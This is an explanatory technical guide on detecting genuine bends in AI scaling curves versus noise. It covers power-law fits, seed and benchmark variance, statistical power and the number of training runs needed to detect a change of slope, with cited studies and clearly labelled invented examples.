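# Telling a real bend in an AI scaling curve from noise

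## What a bend is and what can be mistaken for one

A scaling curve plots the performance of AI models against the resources that went into them, usually training compute but sometimes model size or the amount of training data. Looser versions use the release date instead. Developers use these curves to forecast what a larger model will achieve before paying to train it. Outsiders use them to argue that progress has stalled or sped up, and both are claims that the curve has changed slope. These claims are hard to check because there are few models at the largest scale, each is expensive, and any one of them can land above or below the curve for reasons unrelated to scale.

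### Curves, axes and slopes

The vertical axis usually shows loss, a model's average prediction error on text. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

Training compute, the usual horizontal axis, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (Our World in Data, 2025). A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of training tokens. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to estimate that training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 4 trillion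 tokens took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Because compute varies by factors of thousands or millions between models, researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A factor of ten is a decade. If the loss axis is logarithmic too, a relation known as a power law becomes a straight line:

L = A·C^(−α), so log L = log A − α·log C

Here L is the loss, C the compute and A a constant. The exponent α is the steepness of the line, called the "slope" below. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, on a trend that held over eight orders of magnitude. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, the loss falls about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. With half that exponent, 10^(−0.025) is about 0.94 and the loss falls about 6%. If the slope halves, an improvement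 that used to take ten times the compute therefore takes a hundred times.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, though they noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Later papers usually include that limit in the formula as a constant, the irreducible loss, and only the loss above it follows the straight line. Even that part may not have a single slope. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, treats the power law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. No law of nature rules out a bend, so the only way to find out whether one has happened is to look at the data.

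### Four patterns that look alike at first

A bend is a lasting change of slope, upward or downward, at a position on the horizontal axis called the break point. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes curves made of several straight segments on logarithmic axes, with joints that can be sharp or spread over a wide range of compute. Three other patterns can be mistaken for a bend. A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old slope continues, which a change of data mixture might cause. An outlier is a single run that went wrong or did unusually well. A curve that is smoothly nearing its floor flattens gradually and has no break point.

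Suppose a laboratory trains four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The first three have losses of 3.00, 2.67 and 2.38, which fall on a line with an exponent of 0.05. The line predicts a loss of 2.12 for the fourth model, but its loss is 2.25. In the table below, the first row continues the old line, and each of the four patterns under it produces 2.25 at the fourth run. The figures are invented, and compute is relative to the first run.

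| Pattern | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× | 100,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line, no change | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.12 | 1.89 | 1.69 |
| Bend (exponent halves after the third run) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.01 |
| Level shift (loss 6% higher, old slope) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Outlier (fourth run only) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.25 | 1.89 | 1.69 |
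| Smooth approach to a floor of 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 2.10 |

A fifth run, with ten times the compute of the fourth, would distinguish most of these explanations. A result of 1.89 would mean the fourth run was an outlier, and 2.01 would point to a level shift. The bend and the floor are much harder to tell apart because their predictions differ by 0.04 at the fifth run and by about 0.09 at the sixth, which would take a hundred times as much compute as the fourth. The floor curve also misses the second and third runs by less than 2%. Whether that rules it out depends on how noisy the runs are.

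Some checks take less compute than training a larger model. Repeating the fourth run with a different random seed will show whether bad luck caused the poor result, but it won't reveal a badly chosen learning rate, which would harm both runs in the same way. If the laboratory changed its data or code before the fourth run, it can train a small model with the new set-up. If that model is also 6% worse, that suggests a level shift. Extra runs between the existing ones help distinguish a sharp bend from a floor, because a sharp bend leaves straight stretches on both sides of the break point, while a floor leaves curvature everywhere.

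A bend and a floor can be confused in real data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports several fits to the losses of models trained with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. A plain power law gave an exponent of 0.044. Adding a floor, estimated at about 0.99, raised the exponent to 0.065. A broken power law gave 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale, which would mean the slope fell by more than two-thirds. The paper argues that a single exponent is inadequate and favors the two-regime account. That may be right, but a curve with two exponents has more freedom to follow the points, so a closer fit alone would not show that the regimes are real. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor out can also understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

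Epidemiologists have a standard equation for separating jumps from changes of slope, since they often need to know whether a new law changed the trend in some illness. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places, after which they estimate that hospital admissions for acute coronary events dropped by 11%. They modelled that drop as a level shift. The general equation, in the form that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in their *Corrigendum to* the tutorial, settled on, is

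Y = β₀ + β₁·T + β₂·X + β₃·(T − T₀)·X

where Y is the outcome, T is time, T₀ is the moment of the change, and X is 0 before it and 1 after it. The old slope is β₁, the level shift is β₂ and the change of slope is β₃. For a scaling curve without a floor, log loss takes the place of Y and log compute the place of T. The original version multiplied X by T instead of by T − T₀, which turns β₂ into the gap between the two lines at T = 0. On a compute axis that is the gap for a model trained with a single arithmetic operation, a number of no interest to anyone.

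The equation also shows why one or two points past the break are too few. One point gives one measured gap but leaves two unknowns, β₂ and β₃, so a jump, a bend or any mixture of the two could explain it. Two points give an exact solution for both unknowns, but leave no data to check whether the points are off the line by chance. An analyst who has good reason to rule out a jump in advance needs fewer points. Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist that analysts make this choice before looking at the outcome data, because picking the best-fitting pattern afterwards makes them more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

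### Training ladders and frontier releases

A training ladder is a series of runs at increasing compute in which the experimenter chooses the size of each run and keeps the rest of the recipe as constant as possible. Bhagia and colleagues trained a ladder of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of data. They used the same architecture and data mixture as the two larger models whose results they wanted to predict. The ladder used less than 1% of the compute of those two models.

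By the six-times rule, the largest run on the ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the larger target, with 13 billion parameters, used about 200 times as much. A bend anywhere in that gap would show up only as a missed prediction. The size of the miss depended on the test. For MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the fitted curve came within 0.2% of the 13-billion model's loss on the correct answers. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was off by 16%, and the model did better than predicted. Two models past the end of the ladder are too few to call that an upward bend, and Bhagia and colleagues found that tasks with noisier scores tended to have larger prediction errors.

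Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent ladder that extends to the final model, with tiers from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters below a target of 23 billion, and a fixed number of training tokens per parameter. The developers fitted a power law with a floor and treated changes in compute efficiency below 5% as noise. They report that the final model matched its predicted performance, on a curve that held over four orders of magnitude. The final run would repeat some of its data many times, while small runs using the same pool would have trained mostly on fresh text, so the developers shrank the pool for the small runs until the amount of repetition matched. Otherwise, repetition would have hurt mainly the largest models, and the effect could have looked like a bend caused by scale.

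Released frontier models, the few largest or most capable of their time, make a very different data set because nobody chose their compute to fill in a curve. They also differ in data, architecture and training method, so their results can scatter far more widely than those of repeated runs of one recipe. Their compute is often not public, and *Estimation*, a guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of models, explains that it frequently has to be estimated. Many analysts therefore plot benchmark scores against release date instead of loss against compute.

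The meaning of a bend depends on whether the curve is plotted against time or compute. Suppose the exponent stays at 0.05 while the compute of the largest models grows tenfold every two years. The loss at the frontier then falls by about 5.6% a year. If spending slows so that tenfold growth takes four years, the loss falls by only about 2.8% a year, and the curve against time bends sharply even though the curve against compute stays straight. Conversely, a real decline in returns to compute will not appear on the time axis if developers raise their spending fast enough to offset it. Better recipes also move the time curve without changing how any one recipe scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) connects a speed-up with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. That speed-up coincided with more computation at the time of answering and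 heavier use of reinforcement learning, and a ladder of ordinary pretraining runs would not capture either.

Epoch AI's default data set also filters models by score, keeping only those that scored higher than every earlier release. A lucky high score is included and raises the score the next model must beat, while an unlucky low one is left out. A ladder has no such filter if the experimenter reports every run.

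### False alarms, misses and power

A test for a bend can report one that is not there or miss a real one. The usual procedure assumes there is no bend and computes a P value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption in the statistical model, including that of no bend, were correct. The analyst fixes a threshold in advance, conventionally 5%, and declares a bend if the P value is at or below it. Used on many curves that have no bend, this procedure gives a false alarm about one time in twenty if the other assumptions hold.

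A P value tests every assumption in the model at once. A tiny one means that at least one assumption is probably wrong, but Greenland and colleagues stress that it does not show which one. If the analyst fits a power law without a floor to a curve that has one, enough data will produce a statistically significant bend even though the curve never breaks.

Power is the probability, worked out before the study, that the test will detect a bend of a stated size if the bend is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which accepts missing one such bend in five. Power depends on the size of the bend, so with the same runs a test might be nearly certain to detect a halved exponent and quite unlikely to detect one that fell by a tenth. By the arithmetic of Greenland and colleagues, if two laboratories independently test for the same real bend with 80% power, there is a 64% chance that both find it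 and a 32% chance that exactly one does, which people would read as a contradiction.

Low power also makes a detected bend less likely to be real. If ten of a hundred curves truly bend, a test with 80% power detects eight of them and raises four or five false alarms among the other ninety. With 20% power, it detects only two of the ten but raises just as many false alarms, so most of the bends it reports are false.

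"No bend was detected" and "there is no bend" are therefore different claims. A test with little power will usually detect no bend whether or not there is one, so the second claim needs evidence of its own. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes a way to get it, which is to decide beforehand what size of effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude effects that large, for instance by seeing whether a 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the limits. Suppose the old exponent is 0.05 and the smallest bend that matters is a halving, a change of −0.025. If a ladder gives an interval for the change of −0.005 to +0.005, it supports the claim that no bend of that size occurred, as long as the assumed curve is right. If a handful of frontier models gives an interval of −0.03 to +0.03, the data are compatible with an unchanged slope, a halving or a marked steepening.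 Neither result is significant at the 5% level, and a headline could describe both as "scaling continues".

Epoch AI ran into this problem in its study of acceleration. One of its indexes was built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code. On that index, a single straight line predicted later scores best, and there was no sign of a speed-up. The benchmark itself might explain this, since recent training has not focused on its unusual constraints. But the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI cautioned that its statistical power to detect a break was limited.

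## Measuring the noise around a scaling curve

A run that lands 2% off a curve may be evidence of a bend or just noise, depending on how far similar runs usually stray. The standard deviation, σ, measures this. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about two runs in three land within one σ of the curve and 95% within two. On a logarithmic axis, σ is easiest to state as a percentage of the loss, and researchers have reported values of both 0.2% and 2%. In the invented ladder above, the curve with a floor missed the second run by 1.5%. That miss is more than seven times σ if σ is 0.2%, so the curve is almost certainly wrong, but if σ is 2%, the miss is no evidence against the curve.

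The figure depends on what varies between the runs. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, split the variance of a score (the square of σ) into two parts:

variance of a score = average variance when the same model is tested again + variance between trained models

Testing one model repeatedly measures only the noise from testing. Measuring the noise from training requires training the model several times. Models from different developers also differ in their training recipes, which adds a third source of noise. A test for a bend should use a standard deviation (σ) that includes every source of noise that varied between the points on the curve.

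### Repeating the training run

One random seed sets a model's initial parameters, and another sets the order in which it sees the training data. To measure seed noise, an experimenter trains the same model several times with different seeds and computes

s² = Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)² / (k − 1)

where Lᵢ is the loss of run i, L̄ is the average loss and k is the number of runs. The square root, s, is the estimate of σ.

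In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much the loss varied between runs of a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initialisation and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initialisation changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Their fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.6 for a model of this size, so 0.0082 is roughly 0.2% of the loss. Two independent sources of these sizes would combine to 0.0105, which suggests that their effects do not simply add up. Kim and colleagues point to earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation in the final loss. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports that losses differed by up to 0.0029 even between runs with the same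 nominal seed.

However, five runs are a small sample for estimating a standard deviation. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true σ, as a multiple of the estimate, assuming the noise is normal.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

By this table, the true value behind the 0.0082 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.024, so the shortfall from 0.0105 may be chance. Three seeds, a common choice in published work, give only a loose upper bound on σ. Pooling runs from several model sizes makes better use of the compute. The experimenter repeats runs at each size, adds up the squared deviations from that size's average, and divides by the number of runs minus the number of sizes. Two runs at each of ten sizes estimate σ as precisely as eleven runs at one size, if the noise is the same at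 every size.

Seed noise may also differ between set-ups. The ratios in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that two runs of a 124-million-parameter model differed by 0.011 to 0.016 on average over the course of training, which corresponds to a σ of 0.010 to 0.014. That is somewhat higher than the 0.0082 of Kim and colleagues, but an estimate from five runs is too uncertain to show that the difference is real. A laboratory is safer measuring σ on its own set-up than borrowing it from another paper.

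The 2% figure comes from machine translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, drew five different training sets at each of three sizes (250,000, 500,000 and a million sentence pairs) and trained a fresh network on each. The test loss had a standard deviation of up to 2%. They changed the contents of the training set, not just its order, which probably makes a large difference with small datasets. They expected less variation with more data.

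### Testing the same model again

A test set is a sample of text, so the loss on it is an estimate too. If the losses on individual sequences have a standard deviation of s and the set contains n sequences, the average has a standard error of s/√n. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) used 204,800 sequences in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. With an illustrative s of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.001. Much of this error doesn't affect the slope of a ladder, because a test set that happens to be slightly too hard raises every point by a similar amount. It does matter when an analyst combines losses from different test sets.

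Benchmarks have far fewer items. For a model that solves half of 500 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Scores also change when a model attempts the same tasks twice, since language models usually pick each token partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this for coding agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, for 60,000 attempts in total.

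Runs of the same combination had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output deterministic, did not remove the variation. On one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens and then worded the next thought slightly differently. One then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory solved the problem.

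The number of runs needed to compare two agents follows from a standard formula. For 80% power at the 5% level, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs, where δ is the true difference between them. With a σ of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent and a difference of 1 point takes 36. These are repeated tests of finished models. They can show that one particular model beats another, but a second model trained with the same recipe might still score differently.

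The harness, meaning the software and settings used for a test, can affect scores much more than chance does. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, a gap about twenty times the typical run-to-run σ. DeepSWE-preview did slightly better with the scaffold that gave Devstral-2 its lower score, so no fixed correction would put the two sets of scores on one scale. If the scores on a curve switch from one scaffold to another at some date, the change could look like a level shift or a bend.

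Reruns also don't measure the effect of choosing one benchmark over another. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues repeated each test 30 times, covering ten prompting strategies and twelve models on six benchmarks. On one benchmark the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, as happens when the two averages are about one σ apart. But effects shared by a whole run explained only about 1% of the variance in results for individual questions. Differences in question difficulty, and in which systems did well on which questions and benchmarks, explained far more. Running a benchmark thirty times therefore gives a precise score on that benchmark, but doesn't show whether another set of questions would have put the model elsewhere on the curve.

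### Benchmarks too noisy to carry a trend

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared 30 benchmarks by their ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores among 25 models of the same size trained on different data. Noise is how much a score varies over the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) of a training run. Both are measured relative to the average score. To check their measure of noise, they trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these training runs (R² of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order).

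They also fitted curves to the results of models with up to about a billion parameters and used those curves to predict the results of a model with 13 billion. The table compares the usual score, such as the percentage of correct answers, with bits per byte, which, like loss, depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Prediction error, usual score | Prediction error, bits per byte |
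|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

On GSM8K, the best and worst of the 25 models were little more than one σ apart. Small models solve so few of its problems that their scores are mostly noise, so a curve fitted to those scores can't support a claim about its slope. Bits per byte can still show progress on problems that the model gets wrong. The signal-to-noise ratio is not enough on its own to judge a benchmark. SQuAD has low noise, but the prediction in bits per byte was off by 27.8%, which suggests that the curve was wrong. Across all 30 benchmarks,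 noise in the large model's score accounted for about 43% of the variation in prediction error.

In other multi-seed experiments, the noise also depended heavily on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed, while HellaSwag and perplexity, a loss-based measure, stayed relatively stable. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports scaling laws refitted with three seeds at each of three model sizes. The fits were stable on most benchmarks but noisier on reasoning-heavy ones such as StrategyQA.

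### Scatter between recipes

The ratios from Heineman and colleagues can also be used to estimate recipe scatter roughly. Twenty-five draws from a normal distribution typically span about four standard deviations. The ratio of 9.8 for accuracy on MMLU therefore implies that the scatter between recipes is about 2.5 times the noise of a single run, and the ratio of 35.9 for bits per byte implies about nine times. Those 25 models differed only in their training data, so the scatter between different developers' models is probably larger.

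Seed noise is the wrong σ for a plot of different developers' models because it can be much smaller than the true scatter around the trend. If the true scatter is nine times the seed noise, a model that is one σ from the trend will appear to be nine σ away. An analyst who uses seed noise will therefore often mistake ordinary scatter for a bend.

Nobody outside a company can rerun its recipe, so for released models the estimate has to come from the residuals, the vertical distances rᵢ between the points and the fitted curve. With n points and p fitted parameters,

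σ² ≈ Σrᵢ² / (n − p)

The residuals around a fitted curve combine the noise from seeds, tests, harnesses and recipes with any error in the curve itself. If the data bend and the analyst fits a straight line, the bend inflates the residuals, which makes the bend harder to detect. A very flexible curve fits the noise and makes the residuals too small. On a ladder, the analyst can compare the residuals with the variation between repeated seeds. Residuals several times larger than the seed noise mean that the curve is wrong or that something else varied, such as how well the experimenter tuned each run. This check isn't available for released models. Models from one developer also tend to lie on the same side of the curve because they share much of their recipe, so ten models from two companies provide less information than ten models from ten companies.

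Changing the training recipe often shifts a scaling curve without changing its slope. Bansal and colleagues trained three translation architectures of about 300 million parameters each on growing amounts of data, and an exponent of 0.285 fitted all three. The curves' levels differed by up to 11% where data was the limiting factor. On the loss curve of Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute produces a difference of that size. Filtering the training data also left the exponent nearly unchanged. Replacing human translations with machine-made ones, however, did change the slope, lowering the exponent from about 0.27 to 0.20.

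A larger sample averages out recipe differences only if they are unrelated to compute. When the newest models have both the most compute and the best recipes, the better recipes steepen the fitted curve, and no value of σ can account for that. A controlled experiment can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time, and can cancel some of the seed noise by comparing runs that share a seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the standard recipe's average benchmark score ranged over 0.5 points across three seeds, but the new recipe's gain over the standard one with the same seed ranged over only 0.2 points. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, pairing did not remove enough noise to settle the sign of the effect, which ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

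### From the noise in a run to the noise in an exponent

A bend is a change in slope, so the analyst needs to know how far noise in the runs moves the fitted exponent. To estimate this with a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst adds a random error of size σ to each point on the fitted curve, fits the curve again, and repeats the process many times. The standard deviation of the resulting exponents measures their spread.

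Bansal and colleagues did this for one of their translation models with 2% noise at every dataset size, and got a standard deviation of 0.02 for the exponent. They proposed this as a yardstick for comparing exponents from two experiments. In one such comparison, tuning dropout (a safeguard against overfitting) separately for each dataset size changed the exponent from 0.27 to 0.23. If each exponent has a standard deviation of 0.02, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.028, so a change of 0.04 could easily be noise.

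The simulated figure is surprisingly large. With the same 2% noise, the slope of a straight line fitted to ten dataset sizes, each double the last, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.003. The extra uncertainty probably arises because fitting the formula also requires estimating how much the model's limited size holds back its performance. This limit dominates with large datasets, so fewer points help determine the exponent, and a change in the estimated limit can offset a change in the exponent.

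Kim and colleagues tested their own curve more directly. They trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, fitted a power law with a floor, and then repeated the training and fitting with two more seeds. The estimated floor changed by at most 0.02. Their main finding rests on a gap several times larger, 0.09, between this floor of 3.43 and the floor for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. They still call the check limited and ask readers to treat the floors as rough estimates. Each fit had only four points for three free parameters, so it was a weak test of the curve's shape.

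Their numbers also show how subtracting a floor increases the relative noise. At 300 million parameters, the fitted loss is about 3.60, of which only 0.17 lies above the floor. The seed noise of 0.0082 is 0.2% of the full loss but nearly 5% of the reducible part. Anyone who subtracts a floor before looking for a bend has to use the second figure and allow for error in the floor itself.

### When a single σ misleads

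So far we have treated σ as constant along the curve, but noise can change with scale. Zhan and colleagues trained small regression networks on datasets of 10 to 2,000 examples, with 50 repeats at each size. With some training methods the variance shrank steadily as data increased, but with others it peaked at an intermediate size. For one method and dataset, the variance was highest at 500 examples, where a single run had only a 14% chance of landing within 10% of the average. The peak stayed in the same place when they used only 20 or 30 of the repeats. These networks are very different from language models, but the results show that adding data doesn't always reduce noise.

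A σ measured only on small models will make an unlucky large run look like a bend if σ grows with model size, and will hide real bends if σ shrinks. The remedy is to repeat runs at several sizes, including the largest the budget allows, and to weight each point by 1/σ², using the σ for its own size. No laboratory can afford ten copies of a frontier run, so σ at that scale is always extrapolated from smaller runs.

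Checkpoints cause a different problem because they look like a cheap supply of extra points. Ajroldi and colleagues saved compute by training each configuration once and branching off at up to eight intermediate amounts of data, from 6 to 200 billion tokens, with a short final phase of training on each branch. They also used the same initialisation and data stream throughout unless stated otherwise. That is an efficient way to study training settings. But the points from one run share its luck, and a test for a bend that counts them as independent will be far too confident. If every pair among k points has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

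k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent points. Nine points with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

Chance variation that lasts for a whole run moves all its points up or down together, which may leave the slope along that run almost unchanged. A chance event halfway through is worse because it affects every checkpoint after it, which puts a bend in the plot of loss against tokens. More checkpoints from the same run will only trace that bend more precisely. The analyst should treat the run as the unit of analysis, for instance by resampling whole runs when computing a confidence interval, and should check whether a second seed bends at the same place. The variation between checkpoints that Heineman and colleagues used is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but its high correlation with seed noise does not mean the two standard deviations are equal.

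*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable, but two of the fifty runs had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with poor benchmark scores. Their parameter statistics became abnormal long before the scores dropped. Both runs were at the largest size, where a bad result looks most like a downward bend.

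A standard deviation is a poor summary of a mixture of healthy and failed runs. Suppose one run in five ends up 5% worse than the rest, and the healthy runs scatter by 0.2%. The overall standard deviation is then 2%. This makes a healthy-looking run that is 1% off seem ordinary, although healthy runs are almost never that far off, and it doesn't show the one-in-five chance of a 5% miss. The common rule of discarding runs more than two standard deviations from the average can also fail. If two runs out of ten fail equally badly, they inflate the standard deviation so much that each lies only 1.9 standard deviations from the average. The median and the typical distance from it are much less sensitive to a few failures.

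Training runs that differ only in their random seed can get different benchmark results even when nothing has visibly gone wrong in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three such fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. All three reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of answers missing the final line the scorer needed ranged from 3% to 41%. An average over these seeds would be a poor guide to how any one run behaves, and a change in accuracy could reflect formatting more than ability. With so few seeds, it is better to plot every run than to show an average with an error bar.

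The experimenter should also decide in advance what counts as a failed run and apply the same rule at every size. A laboratory that restarts its failed large runs but leaves failed small ones in the fit will make the curve look steeper than it is.

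## How many runs are needed, and how far apart in compute

The uncertainty in a bend depends on the noise in a single run, the number of runs, the range of compute they span, and how much of that range lies past the break point. A short formula relates these quantities. It implies that a bend takes far more data to detect than a slope of the same size, and that a bend is hardest to detect near the top of the range, where claims about frontier models usually put it.

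### The standard error of a bend

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute and y the natural logarithm of the loss, so that a change of 0.01 in y is about 1% of the loss. A straight line that bends at a known break point τ has the equation

y = a + b·x + δ·max(0, x − τ) + noise

The last term is a hinge, which is zero up to the break point and rises in a straight line after it, and δ is the change of slope. Epidemiologists use this equation for a change of trend, with the assumption that the level doesn't jump at the break.

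Ordinary least squares estimates δ with variance σ²/R, where R is the sum of squared residuals across the runs when a straight line is fitted to the hinge itself. When R is small, tilting the whole line could explain the data almost as well as bending it.

Suppose n runs lie evenly over L decades, and a fraction q of that range lies beyond the break point. With x rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages over many runs are

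- variance of the hinge: q³/3 − q⁴/4
- covariance of the hinge with x: q²/4 − q³/6
- variance of x: 1/12

The leftover part is the variance of the hinge minus the squared covariance divided by the variance of x. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves q³(1 − q)³/3. Multiplying by n, and by L² to return to decades, gives R, and therefore

standard error of δ = σ√3 / (L·√n·[q(1 − q)]^1.5)

If the break is in the middle of the range, a straight line explains 80% of the hinge's variance, which leaves only 20% for estimating the bend.

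A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a bend when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true bend must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so the minimum detectable bend is 2.8 standard errors.

We can check the formula against published power calculations for the same kind of curve. *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (D'Angelo, 2024) includes a case with 100 evenly spaced points on a range of length 1, a break at 0.6, a slope change of 0.5 and a σ of 0.1. At the stricter 1% level, D'Angelo's method gave a power of 74.9%, and 1,000 simulated datasets gave 73.9%. The formula gives 79%. A slightly higher figure is expected because the formula assumes that the analyst knows where the break is, while D'Angelo's test does not.

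The same paper also shows why researchers have to choose the size of the bend before looking at the data. D'Angelo fitted a bend to one simulated dataset and computed the power to detect a bend of that size. The estimated power was 86.7%, with a 95% interval from 15.8% to 99.8%. Power calculated from an estimated bend is about as uncertain as the estimate, so it is very weak evidence of whether the study was large enough.

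### Range, number and position

The standard error is inversely proportional to the range and to the square root of the number of runs. Doubling the range therefore reduces it as much as quadrupling the number of runs, as long as the same share of runs lies past the break.

The slope of an unbroken line has a standard error of σ√12/(L√n). The standard error for a bend in the middle of the range is four times as large, so detecting a bend takes 16 times as many runs as detecting a slope of the same size. If the slope halves at the bend, the change is only half the size of the original slope, so detecting it takes 64 times as many runs as detecting the original slope. A set of runs that clearly shows loss falling with compute may therefore be far too small to show that the fall has slowed by half.

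The bend's position matters even more. The table shows how many runs the same bend needs at different positions, relative to the number needed when it is in the middle. The last column is for an analyst who cannot rule out a level shift and must also estimate it, which amounts to fitting two separate lines.

| Share of the range past the break | Runs needed, no level shift | Runs needed, level shift allowed |
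|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 1 |
| One quarter | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| One tenth | 21 | 63 |
| One twentieth | 146 | 500 |

If the runs are evenly spaced, allowing for a possible jump in the curve doesn't increase the number needed to detect a bend in the middle of the compute range, because a jump and a bend there look nothing alike once you subtract a straight-line fit from each. Near the top of the range they look very similar, and allowing for a jump multiplies the number of runs needed by up to four.

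When q is small, the standard error is roughly σ√3/(D√m), where m is the number of runs past the break and D is how many decades past it the largest run lies. This approximation doesn't depend on the number of earlier runs, so adding more of them can't make up for having only a few runs just past the break.

### A worked example

Suppose a scaling curve's slope halves from 0.05 to 0.025. On the old line, loss falls by 11.5% per decade of compute in log terms (0.05 × ln 10 = 0.115). After the break, the gap between the curve and the old line grows by 5.8% per decade. If σ is 1% of the loss and the ladder covers six decades, the standard error of the estimated change in slope per decade must be at most 0.0576/2.8, or 0.0206, to reach 80% power.

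If the last decade of compute lies past the break, q is 1/6 and the formula gives 7.4 runs, which rounds up to 8. If only the last half-decade does, q is 1/12 and the formula gives 44 runs, about six times as many.

With only one or two runs past the break, a formula that treats the runs as continuously spread over the range may be inaccurate. The exact calculation places a run at each end of the range and computes R from the runs' actual positions.

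| Method | Last decade past the break | Last half-decade past the break |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 8 | 44 |
| Exact, σ known from other runs | 4 | 27 |
| Exact, σ estimated from the same runs | 7 | about 30 |

The formula underestimates the power here because a real ladder has a run at the very top of its range, where the hinge is tallest, and the smooth version gives that run too little weight. Estimating σ from the same few runs cancels part of that extra power, because the test then needs a threshold higher than 1.96. With eight runs and the last decade of compute past the break, the power is 98% if σ is known and 90% if it is estimated.

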